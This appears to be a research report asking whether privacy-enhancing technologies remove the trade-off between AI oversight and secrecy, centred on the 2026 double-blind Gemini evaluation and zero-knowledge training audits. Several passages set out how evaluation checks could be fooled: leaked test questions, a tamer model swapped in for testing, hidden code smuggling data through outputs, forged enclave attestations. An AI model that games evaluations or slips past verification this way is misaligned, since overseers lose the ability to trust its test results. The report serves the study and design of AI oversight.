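# Whether privacy-enhancing technologies remove the trade-off between AI oversight and secrecy

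## The claim and how to test it

Privacy-enhancing technologies let people use or check data or code while limiting what others learn about it. Some let several parties compute on secret inputs, and some let one party prove a statement without revealing the evidence. Others add noise to published statistics or hide a processor's contents from the machine's owner. Engineers developed many of them to protect personal data. Developers and states say they cannot open their AI models, data and code to outsiders without losing trade or security secrets, and researchers and officials have more recently proposed using these technologies for AI oversight. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) calls them critical tools for building trust in the joint development and sharing of AI models. If they work as their advocates hope, an overseer could check a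 claim about a secret system without seeing the system, and the standard objection to outside oversight would be much weaker.

An evaluator testing whether a new AI model would help someone build a biological weapon may want to keep the test questions secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons: the questions may themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who has seen them can "teach to the test". Test makers worry about the second problem even when nobody means to cheat. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, explains in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so a trustworthy test needs questions that are new to every model. The developer, in turn, wants to keep the model's weights secret. These are the numbers learned in training that determine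 how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model themselves.

When an outside evaluator tests a proprietary model, one side has to expose its secrets to the other. If the evaluator sends the questions through the developer's ordinary interface, they arrive on the developer's machines in plain text. If the developer hands over the weights, it can't take them back. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) describes this as a choice of which side takes the risk. OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes software for such tests, so it has an interest in the problem. Contracts and promises not to keep logs help, but the evaluator still has to trust the developer to be both honest and careful, because test questions can slip into training data by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*,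 cite work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. They also know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights to prevent such leaks.

### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, argue that trade-offs of this kind are less fundamental than they look. They use "structured transparency" to mean arranging an information flow so that agreed parties learn agreed facts and nothing more. The aim is ancient. A secret ballot yields a count without showing who voted for whom, and a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a bag without anyone learning what else is in it. They attribute the difficulty of building such arrangements elsewhere to three problems.

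The copy problem is that whoever receives information can do what they like with it. Law or reputation may punish misuse afterwards, but nothing technical prevents it. The bundling problem is that the fact someone needs usually comes attached to facts they don't. A doorman who needs only proof of age also sees the name and address on a driver's licence, and showing him just the date of birth, cut from the card, wouldn't help because the rest of the card makes the date believable. A trusted inspector could see everything and pass on only the relevant fact, but the inspector would then know more than anyone else and someone would have to watch the inspector, which is the recursive oversight problem. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) later added the edit problem, which is that whoever stores a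 thing can alter it before passing it on, so the users of an audited model cannot tell whether it is still the model that the auditors saw.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues divide the solution into five components, and the weapons test above needs all of them. Input privacy means that participants in a computation do not see one another's inputs, so the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. Output privacy means that nobody can work out the inputs from the result, so the scores must not reveal the questions or let the evaluator rebuild the model. Input verification is assurance that the inputs are genuine and complete, which here means that the developer submitted the model it actually sells and not a less dangerous version. Output verification is assurance that the agreed computation ran correctly and nobody altered the scoring. Flow governance settles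 who may change the arrangement, for instance whether a second round of questions needs both sides' consent. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues compare the five components to the envelope of a letter, the writer's discretion about what to put in it, the signature, the wax seal, and a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

These components conflict. Privacy "exists in tension with verification" because checking has ordinarily meant looking, as when a tax auditor reads the books. According to the paper, the new tools reduce this tension, and in one example it comes close to saying that they remove it. A digital credential can prove that its holder is over eighteen without showing a birth date, "largely eliminating one of the trade-offs" that a plastic card imposes. The paper's general claim is more careful. The tools offer a chance to expand the Pareto frontier, the set of best available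 combinations of oversight and secrecy, where more of one means less of the other. The paper also concedes that the copy problem "can never truly be solved". An evaluator who has learned a score can repeat it to anyone, and software can't prevent that.

### Three claims that people run together

Some advocates say, or come close to saying, that the trade-off disappears. Harack writes that if the United States and China sign an AI treaty, they can check each other's compliance "without having to spill their secrets". *When PETs misbehave* (Balsa and Shvartzshnaider, 2023) traces the appeal of such promises to the privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian's "positive-sum" principle, under which a good design protects privacy without giving up any function. To support the claim, a case would have to show that the overseer learned everything relevant while the secret-holder lost nothing, even through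 the answer itself. This is very hard to show, because the verified statement (the exact claim that the verifier learns to be true) is itself information about the secret. A rival who learns that a training run stayed below the limit has learned something about the run. The trade-off can therefore disappear only if the holder doesn't mind the verified statement getting out. Harack qualifies his own claim when he discusses the details, warning that today's confidential computing (computing inside secure enclaves) may not protect state secrets from a great power that tries hard to break it.

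A more modest claim is that privacy-enhancing technologies improve the trade-off, even if they don't remove it, by allowing more checking for the same disclosure or less disclosure for the same checking. OpenMined says its software can do this for AI evaluations. Testing the claim requires a comparison with the best older arrangement, because almost anything looks good next to no oversight at all. Older arrangements can be quite refined. The essay *Security without Dystopia* lists caps on the number of queries, time windows for access, and permissions that require several keyholders to agree. It also cites the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union made of each other's missile sites, under agreed limits on how often and how closely inspectors could look. A fair comparison also includes practical drawbacks, and the survey *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial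 Intelligence* (2025) describes many of the tools as immature, slow to run and hard to implement.

A more sceptical claim is that privacy-enhancing technologies only move trust to someone else. Balsa, Nissenbaum and Park make this claim in *Cryptography, Trust and Privacy* (2022), using WhatsApp as an example. Its encryption is supposed to keep users' messages from WhatsApp itself, but WhatsApp writes the app and could switch the encryption off in an update. On their account, users are reassured because a wider community of security experts has examined the system. Much of the literature promises more. *'Must Fix Trust'* (2025) collects examples, including the statement that differential privacy does away with the trusted third party. Listing everyone who could leak the secret or fake the result, before and after the technology is introduced, would settle such a dispute.

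A developer may be much better off trusting a chip maker with no stake in the matter than trusting a rival, so relocating trust may be what moves the frontier. But it doesn't make the trade-off disappear in the strict sense, because a secret that depends on somebody's good behaviour is still at risk.

### What each tool guarantees and assumes

Every cryptographic guarantee depends on assumptions. Balsa and colleagues name three kinds: that certain mathematical problems are hard, that the parties behave as the protocol expects, and that developers have implemented the protocol correctly. Researchers often leave the third unstated, though bugs and human error are far more likely to cause a failure than a breakthrough in mathematics. The Royal Society's *The current state of assurance in establishing trust in PETs* adds that each technology supports a different trust relationship and so needs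 a different kind of assurance.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. In the classic example, two millionaires learn which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Murphy and Shrishak, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell's definition, that the parties "should learn their output and nothing else". Many protocols split each input into pieces and distribute them among the participants (the later section on wages, taxes and crop bids shows how). These protocols assume that not too many participants pool their pieces. Some also assume that everyone follows the steps, while stronger versions detect cheating but require more computation and communication. No version ensures that the inputs are true, so if a millionaire lies about his balance,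 the result can be wrong. The output itself can also reveal an input. When two people compute only the sum of their salaries, each can subtract their own salary to find the other's.

A commitment is a digital seal that fixes a secret value so that its owner cannot change it later without detection. In a common design, the owner mixes the value with random padding, runs both through a one-way function and publishes the short result. The seal must be hiding, meaning that nobody can recover the value from it, and binding, meaning that the owner cannot later open it to show a different value. In that design, both properties depend on the function being as hard to reverse or trick as cryptographers believe. A commitment does not show that the value was true when its owner sealed it, so a developer can commit to a doctored training log as easily as to an accurate one. Harack's proposal for treaties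 therefore relies on hardware that generates the seals while the computation runs, in a way the other side finds credible.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a prover, the party that makes a claim about something secret, convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. Such a proof has three defining properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
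- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier could have produced a convincing-looking record of the exchange alone, and so cannot have learned anything from it except that the statement holds.

In a familiar illustration, a colour-blind verifier has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks the prover whether he swapped them. A prover who sees colours always answers correctly. A bluffer has an even chance of guessing right each time, and so about one chance in a million of guessing right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the verifier is almost certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

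*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a chain of cryptographic proofs that would let a user check, without seeing the weights, that an answer came from a particular model and that the developer trained this model with a particular algorithm on a particular dataset. The scheme relies on correct code, on mathematical problems that are hard to solve, and on assumptions about the world outside the proof. A proof shows only that a statement holds for certain numbers. Input verification has to establish whether those numbers describe the whole dataset and whether the developer has another model elsewhere.

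Differential privacy protects only the output. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, and statisticians usually meet it by adding random noise. For any two datasets that differ in one person's record, no set of possible results may be more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other, where e is the constant 2.718... and ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss parameter. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy and more noise; the census case gives the formula. The great attraction of this limit is that it holds whatever else an attacker knows. In the usual arrangement, though, a trusted party must hold the raw data, add the noise and track the total privacy loss, which grows with every release. The guarantee also fits AI oversight poorly, because it hides one person's contribution to a dataset, whereas a developer's trade secret is more like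 a property of the whole dataset.

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that encrypts the data it works on so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive its own signing key. The chip makes a new key for encrypting memory every time the enclave starts. It also issues an attestation, a signed report of which software the enclave is running. Two parties who distrust each other can read the software and check the attestation before sending in their secrets. The millionaires could settle their question this way too. This protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, that the chip's secrets never leak, and that the software has no security flaws. Trask, Messing and colleagues expressly decline to call this a "trustless system".

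### The sceptics, and a partial reply

Maria Helen Murphy, a legal scholar, and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties think this framing concedes too much. They object that the tools reduce privacy to confidentiality. Engineers who adopt a definition like Lindell's treat privacy as a property of data instead of a right people have, yet a company can keep every record hidden and still profile and steer the people behind the records. They also object that the tools favour whoever runs the infrastructure, because modern versions need so many resources that only the few firms that control operating systems, browsers and app stores can realistically deploy them at scale. *The PET Paradox* (van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses, 2026) similarly argues that Amazon uses these tools in Sidewalk, its cloud connectivity service, to entrench its own power, although engineers conceived them to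 curb corporate and state power.

Murphy and Shrishak's best example is Apple's 2021 plan to look for child sexual abuse images among photos bound for its iCloud storage. A program called NeuralHash would compute a fingerprint of each photo on the user's own device. The system would then compare it, partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers, with fingerprints from the database of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Many storage providers scan unencrypted files on their servers, so by the narrow measure Apple's design disclosed less. Critics said that attackers could fool the fingerprints, that innocent photos could match, and that the system could be used for surveillance. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. The following year its director of user privacy concluded that Apple could not have carried out the plan without endangering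 its users' security and privacy.

The system enhanced privacy by its own specification, and Murphy and Shrishak do not say that the cryptography failed. Its designers had not accounted for a state that might use it against political opponents. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider make a broader point about scanning on users' devices that matters for every case in this report: the absence of an alert discloses information, just as an alert does. If the scanner works, the authorities learn, without a warrant, that every phone that triggers no alert holds none of the listed material.

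In their 2020 paper, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and ask of any supposedly ideal information flow, "ideal for whom?" They expect to need a patchwork of technical, institutional and social measures in which no single tool is a panacea. Legislators could, for example, require that personal data stay on the user's device. On this view, Apple's method was clever, but cryptography could not settle the dispute over its purpose. This seems a fair answer to the charge of narrowness, since the framework leaves open which flows are good. It is a weaker answer on infrastructure, because the firm that owns the machines has little reason to install a scheme that spreads control among regulators, rivals and civic groups, as flow governance could in principle do, unless a law or a powerful customer requires it.

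The two objections also carry different weight when the secrets belong to companies and states. The objection that the tools offer only confidentiality becomes somewhat weaker, because confidentiality is what these secret-holders want. That objection still applies in full where the data describe people, as in a census or on a social network. The objection about infrastructure becomes stronger, because the party under oversight may own the equipment. In the 2026 tests of a Gemini model, for example, Google supplied both the model and the cloud.

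### Four questions for every case

Each case ends with answers to the same four questions.

1. What stayed secret? The answer has to say from whom, and whether the protection covered the real secret or a stand-in.
2. What did the result itself disclose? Apple's silent scanner shows why this needs asking separately. Anything here that the secret-holder would rather have kept counts against the claim that the trade-off disappears.
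3. Whom did the parties still have to trust? This includes firms, devices and mathematical conjectures as well as people, and the useful comparison is with whom they would have had to trust otherwise.
4. Would the cooperation have happened without the technology? Only a "no", or a "yes, but with much more exposed", supports the claim that the frontier moved. It is the hardest of the four to answer, since nobody can rerun history. The best available evidence is a party that had refused on grounds of secrecy and agreed once the tool existed. The best evidence on the other side is a similar project that went ahead on contracts alone.

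## The 2026 double-blind tests of a Gemini model

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, without seeing the model's weights or showing Google their questions. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Both used secure enclaves on Google Cloud, and OpenMined's PySyft software coordinated the tests.

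Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a choice between risking the test questions and risking the model weights. They claim that double-blind evaluations "eliminate this compromise", which comes close to saying that the trade-off disappears.

AVERI took its questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set, and no model had processed them before. They test whether a model will help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or violent crime, produce hate speech, or encourage self-harm. Outside suppliers produced them under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons limited their circulation even among its own working groups. Singapore's institute used its own private set to test for content that would be harmful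 in Singapore's context.

Most of what outsiders know about the pilot comes from people who took part in it. *Double Blind Evals* has thirty authors, half of them at Google, and its lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations. AVERI had weaker ties to Google. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said that it took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind. The joint paper nonetheless openly describes the pilot's shortcomings, which are the best evidence against Google's broader claim.

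### How an enclave shows what it is running

Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who don't want to trust the cloud company. Encrypted memory protects against the company reading the customer's data. Attestation protects against the company pretending to run the customer's program while running another one and sending back false results.

The chain of evidence begins with the chip's signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, the whole chain fails.

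A genuine chip can run untrustworthy software, so the machine also measures its software at startup. It measures each program by running it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The firmware fingerprints the operating system before starting it, the operating system does the same for the next layer, and so on up to the application. The chip then signs the whole set of fingerprints to produce the attestation.

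A fingerprint is of little use to someone who doesn't know which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer to have a reproducible build, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file with the same fingerprint. One honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution, so customers don't all have to do this themselves.

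Before sending any data, the customer traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. The customer also supplies a random number, which the chip must include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The customer uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested machine, where the operator can't read the data.

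The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of a model's arithmetic, needs its own check. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes this check for NVIDIA's chips. The GPU signs a report with a key that traces back to an identity key inside the device. The checker asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, then compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA also supplies. The Gemini pilot used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, so the evaluators had to trust both manufacturers. On a similar machine, Schambach and colleagues timed the processor and GPU attestations together at about 1.2 seconds.

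The trusted computing base is everything that a customer has to rely on. A flaw in any layer can undo the protection, and the lowest layers are the manufacturer's closed code, which outsiders can't rebuild. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because anyone who relies on the chip's signature already trusts the chip's maker. They add that the closed code is the same for every user, so an operator can't give one victim a special version.

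The higher layers need more attention than their makers usually give them. An ordinary operating system lets administrators log in remotely, so they could change the program after the chip had signed its report. An enclave therefore needs a stripped-down system without remote login, keyboard or screen. Schambach and colleagues found a practical case of this weakness in Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their cloud machines. Its administrators have enough privileges to enter a confidential machine and read its data unless the designers take further precautions.

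### From one customer to two

In the uses described so far, the enclave protects one customer from the operator, and that customer trusts the program because they chose it. In a double-blind evaluation, two customers share the machine, and neither has reason to trust the other's program. Attestation alone doesn't help, because the chip would correctly certify even a program that copies all the evaluator's questions to Google.

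The two millionaires avoid this danger by reading the short program that compares their balances. An AI evaluation is harder because the code may be secret too, so each side would have to approve code it isn't allowed to read. Google's inference code, which combines the weights with a question to produce an answer, contains trade secrets, and the evaluator's code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for.

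Trask and colleagues get round this by observing that although a developer's secret sequence of operations may be valuable, each operation, such as adding two arrays of numbers, comes from a public library like PyTorch. A party may therefore black out parts of its code if the hidden parts call only operations on an agreed allowlist. None of these operations can send data over a network or save it where an outsider could fetch it. OpenMined's tool syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list, so the evaluator can be confident, without learning what the hidden code computes, that it cannot send the questions out.

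An allowlist of this kind blocks network connections, but hidden code can still influence what the enclave releases, so it matters who receives the output. If Google received it, Google's hidden code could in principle copy the questions into it. If the evaluator receives it, the evaluator's hidden code might disguise pieces of the weights as answers. Trask and colleagues therefore require that the evaluator's hidden code use only operations that don't leak intellectual property. This condition is much vaguer than a ban on network access, and in practice someone has to read the visible code to judge whether it is met.

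The full procedure then runs as follows:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, and no other privilege.
2. Each party asks for the attestation and checks it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each party can upload a fake version of its model or test, with the same format as the real one, for the other to practise on.
4. Each party uploads its real model or questions, and its code with any redactions.
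5. Each party reads what it can of the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the code, sends the result to the agreed recipient or recipients, and shuts down.

### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined had already tried most of this procedure in 2024 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the parties used stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model anyone can download, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestations.

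With everyone on the same call, the parties took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run one evaluation. Moving the model and data into the enclave, computing, and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time working out what they were agreeing to. The total excludes the time each organisation had spent getting permission to take part. Some participants found the technical detail overwhelming and asked for something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without requiring users to read certificates.

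This was a test of the procedure, since nobody stood to lose anything if the protection failed. The researcher who wrote the evaluation could also see GPT-2's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. That did no harm because the model was public, but a company would want to hide the architecture of a commercial model. Trask and his colleagues later developed the allowlist for redacted code to address this problem.

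### What the pilot left unchecked

The Gemini tests put real Google weights at stake and used real questions from the evaluators, but the team did not carry out the design in full. To put all of Gemini's hidden code under the allowlist, engineers would have had to rebuild the model's software from parts available in open libraries, which Trask and colleagues judged too large a job for the project. Some of Google's proprietary code stayed in, and the evaluators could not inspect all of it or confine it to the allowlist. As a sensible precaution, the model server exchanged data with the rest of the system through a channel internal to the machine. AVERI knew about the gap and accepted it, but this meant that part of Google's code ran without the safeguard that made an enclave safe for two customers who distrust each other.

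AVERI could only partly check the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and the fingerprints users should expect, and outsiders have validated Google's build process. But nobody outside Google can reproduce a particular build, because the process uses one of Google's private signing keys. AVERI could confirm that the machine was running the version Google had published, but couldn't rebuild that version to check that it contained only the published code.

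In the pilot, Google's own services also verified the chip's attestation report and signed the result, whereas the design has each participant check the report without depending on a central service. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot's arrangement requires more trust in Google.

All these gaps involve the company being tested, which changes the meaning of the paper's central assumption that the cloud operator and the chip maker won't collude. A hospital renting a machine from Google can accept this fairly easily, since Google has little to gain from the hospital's files. AVERI, however, was in effect renting from the company whose model it was testing. It had to assume that Intel and NVIDIA wouldn't help Google get the questions, and that Google couldn't get them by itself. The first assumption seems safe enough, because either chip maker would be risking its reputation over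 some test questions. The second is harder to accept, because Google wrote the inference code, built the operating system, and ran the service that attested to both.

The arrangement put AVERI's secret at much greater risk than Google's. The model weights stayed in Google's own cloud, where the enclave had to protect them only from an evaluator with no physical access to the machine. AVERI sent its questions to a building that Google controlled.

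Control of the building matters because academic teams showed in 2025 that physical access to a server can defeat the attestation of current enclaves. Manufacturers have not since fixed this weakness. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes such attacks as real and documented, and explains that a valid signature looks the same whether the chip made it or an attacker made it using a key taken from the chip. Someone with such a key could present a false enclave, and an evaluator who did every check correctly would still send it the questions. The danger is remote for most customers because intruders seldom get into data centres, but the operator's own staff already have physical access. An operator who can carry out such an attack doesn't need the chip maker's help, so the assumption that the two won't collude protects less than it seems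 to.

There is no sign that Google tried anything of the kind. To read the questions, it would have had to deceive its partners deliberately. The pilot seems to protect best against accidental leaks, because an enclave that encrypts its memory and shuts down after the test leaves very little data behind. Google could not have seen the prompts by accident, which is a narrower claim than Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

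A future test could use a neutral company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did, so that Google would not operate the machines on which its own model was tested. In their account of that trial, Trask and colleagues also point out that anyone the parties trust can run the attestation service. But using another company's cloud would transfer to Google the risk that AVERI had borne. Google would have to send its weights to machines controlled by another company, quite possibly a competitor, and rely on the same chips to protect them.

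Some companies are working on that half of the problem. In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, released a standard called Weight Custody Manifest. It lets a developer send out encrypted weights with a list of conditions. A key broker releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation meets those conditions, and the developer can withdraw access later if they change. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors, according to Help Net Security. But the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Stolen keys are also still a problem under the standard, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved it.

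Commercial experience with enclaves is brief and not entirely reassuring. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only inside enclaves. Three providers are a tiny sample, and a disconnection doesn't prove that an enclave failed. Miller also reports that providers of this kind keep public logs of attestations and code changes, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. Such logs would let outsiders recheck a double-blind test afterward, but they can't make up for code that nobody outside Google may read.

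### Size, speed and paperwork

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a convenient model to start with. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model's preview to 17 June 2025, more than fourteen months before the announcement, and the model fitted on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google was risking less than it would with its newest and largest model. Trask and colleagues note that leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and that testing them will take clusters of many machines with encrypted connections between them. Clusters also create new ways for information to leak. According to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary facts about a model even if nobody can read the messages.

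It is uncertain how much confidential mode slows a model. The joint paper puts the slowdown at less than 5%, a figure from a 2023 post on NVIDIA's own technical blog. Schambach and colleagues measured a much larger one on an H200, the H100's successor, running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Confidential mode reduced the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model produced per second by between 35% and 63%. Most of the delay arises when data passes between the processor and the GPU, because the machine has to encrypt it and make extra copies. The loss was generally smaller when the model handled many requests at once, because large batches keep the GPU busy for longer between transfers. Two of the study's four authors work for Scontain, whose confidential-computing software it uses, so they had little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. Running at half speed would be acceptable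 for a short test, but an evaluation in which a large model works on long tasks for days would become noticeably more expensive.

Trask and colleagues write that the main bottleneck is now the human coordination needed "for legal agreements and code review". In the rehearsal, too, computation took only a small share of the time, so faster chips won't help much. Each new pairing of developer and evaluator brings different code to read and different lawyers to satisfy, and every redaction gives the reviewers something more to dispute. Trask and colleagues hope that standard attestation procedures will eventually reduce this work to something like the browser's padlock. The padlock works because millions of sites use the same few protocols, and AI evaluations are far from that uniform.

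A simpler way to keep test questions from developers is to have a trusted body hold the questions and run the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started such a programme in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, model providers submit their models, NIST tests them on datasets that the developers can't see, and the providers learn how they compare with others. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety. A developer and an outside owner of test data who both trust NIST need no allowlist or reproducible build. The drawback, as with any trusted inspector, is that NIST ends up holding everyone's secrets, and a developer that won't give its weights to an evaluator may not want to give them to a government either.

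NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, five months before Google's announcement. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says that the two will use PySyft and its successors for evaluations in which the data, model or test must remain confidential, and that the findings will inform voluntary standards. NIST has its own sequestered test facility, so its interest in this technology suggests that it doesn't expect every developer and data owner to hand over their models and data.

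### What the evaluators learned, and who else did

Only AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them. According to MINT Lab, which cites an account by AVERI's Carly Tryens, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The partners published the method and named the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but they did not publish a safety score or any other results.

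The parties could have made the score public, because the procedure lets them choose who receives the result. Withholding it is defensible in a first trial meant to find out whether the technology worked, but it would be poor practice for oversight. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to interpret the results, judge their quality and limits, and replicate them where feasible. Secret questions make replication difficult, though another evaluator could in principle run the same ones in another enclave. Without a published score, others cannot interpret the results or judge their quality and limits. Even a good published score would have needed careful reading, since MLCommons warns that doing well on its benchmark doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical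 weakness.

Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but the published procedure also lacks a step that ties the uploaded weights to the Gemini that Google's customers use. This problem, known as input verification, would matter a good deal if a company had to pass such a test before selling a model, because it would then have a reason to submit a tamer version. Evaluators could catch a crude substitution by asking the model in the enclave and the public service the same harmless questions and comparing the answers. A commitment to the weights that also applied to the model the company sells would be a stronger check, but someone would still have to verify what the company's own servers were running.

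### Answers to the four questions

The evaluators never saw the model's weights, which were the actual weights of a commercial product. Their questions stayed out of Google's ordinary logs and training data. It is doubtful that the questions would have stayed secret if Google had been determined to read them, because so much of the system was Google's own.

The result itself disclosed little. AVERI saw Gemini's answers to its questions, but anyone can question this model through its public interface. Google learned something from AVERI's report about where the model was weak, and perhaps a little about what the questions were testing. The public learned nothing about the model's safety. The pilot therefore can't show that full oversight and full secrecy are compatible, because it kept disclosure low partly by telling the public nothing.

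Both parties still had to trust Intel and NVIDIA for the chips and OpenMined for the software that enforced their agreement. AVERI also relied on Google for the code it couldn't read, the operating system it couldn't rebuild and the attestation service. It still needed Google to be honest, but it depended much less on Google being careful than it would have with the ordinary interface.

Some test of this model would almost certainly have happened without the technology. Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and promises not to keep logs have long kept outside test questions confidential, and no party is on record as having refused a test of Gemini until the enclave was ready. The reserve questions, which MLCommons had never let any model process, were probably harder to obtain. Without an enclave, MLCommons could have let AVERI use them once through the ordinary interface and then retired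 them. The cooperation would probably have happened anyway, but with more information exposed. This supports the claim that the technology moved the frontier, though only modestly and for one small model.

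## Zero-knowledge audits of how a model was trained

The double-blind tests examined how a finished model answers questions. A photographer who suspects that a developer trained a model on her pictures may not be able to confirm this from the model's answers. She would have to search the training data, which the developer treats as a trade secret. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proposes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer searches the data itself and proves that it did so honestly. The data never leave the developer's machines, so the photographer doesn't have to trust an enclave or a chip maker.

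The paper considers three older ways of doing this. The developer could publish its data, weights and random seed so that anyone could repeat the training, but then none of them would be secret. Secure multiparty computation would keep them secret, but the versions that withstand cheating require sending enormous amounts of data. By the paper's rough calculation, training even an eight-layer image network this way might take 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in network fees. A trusted auditor could inspect everything, if the two sides could agree on one.

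### From data to weights to answers

The first half of ZkAudit proves where the weights came from:

1. The developer commits to each training item separately and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers, which the developer can't influence, fixes the order in which training will use the items.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model. For each batch of items, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the new weights follow from the old weights, the batch and the stated procedure.
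4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second half, an outsider sends a question as a program that takes the data and weights as input. The developer runs the program, then publishes the output and a proof that it ran this program on the committed data and weights.

The training procedure is stochastic gradient descent. The model makes predictions for a batch of training examples, and the software works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the errors, then adjusts every weight slightly. Earlier systems could prove that a realistic network's predictions were computed correctly, but could not do the same for the backward step.

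Proof systems of this kind calculate with whole numbers, so ZkAudit multiplies every value by a scale factor and rounds it. Rounding is a real difficulty in training, because each change to a weight is tiny and a system that always rounds down loses many of them. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number instead. To prove that b is a divided by c, correctly rounded, the developer supplies a remainder r and shows that

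2a + c = 2c·b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 17 divided by 5, b is 3 and r is 9, and both sides of the equation equal 39. The verifier can confirm that the equation holds at every such step without seeing the numbers. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, the older rounding method lowered accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the system on a small film recommender and on MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the scale factor, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. On collections of skin, flower and car photographs, the models came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary training. The team estimated that proving a whole run could cost as little as $282 if the developer accepted a loss of up to one percentage point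 in accuracy. They carried out the training but did not generate every proof for it.

### A copyright audit

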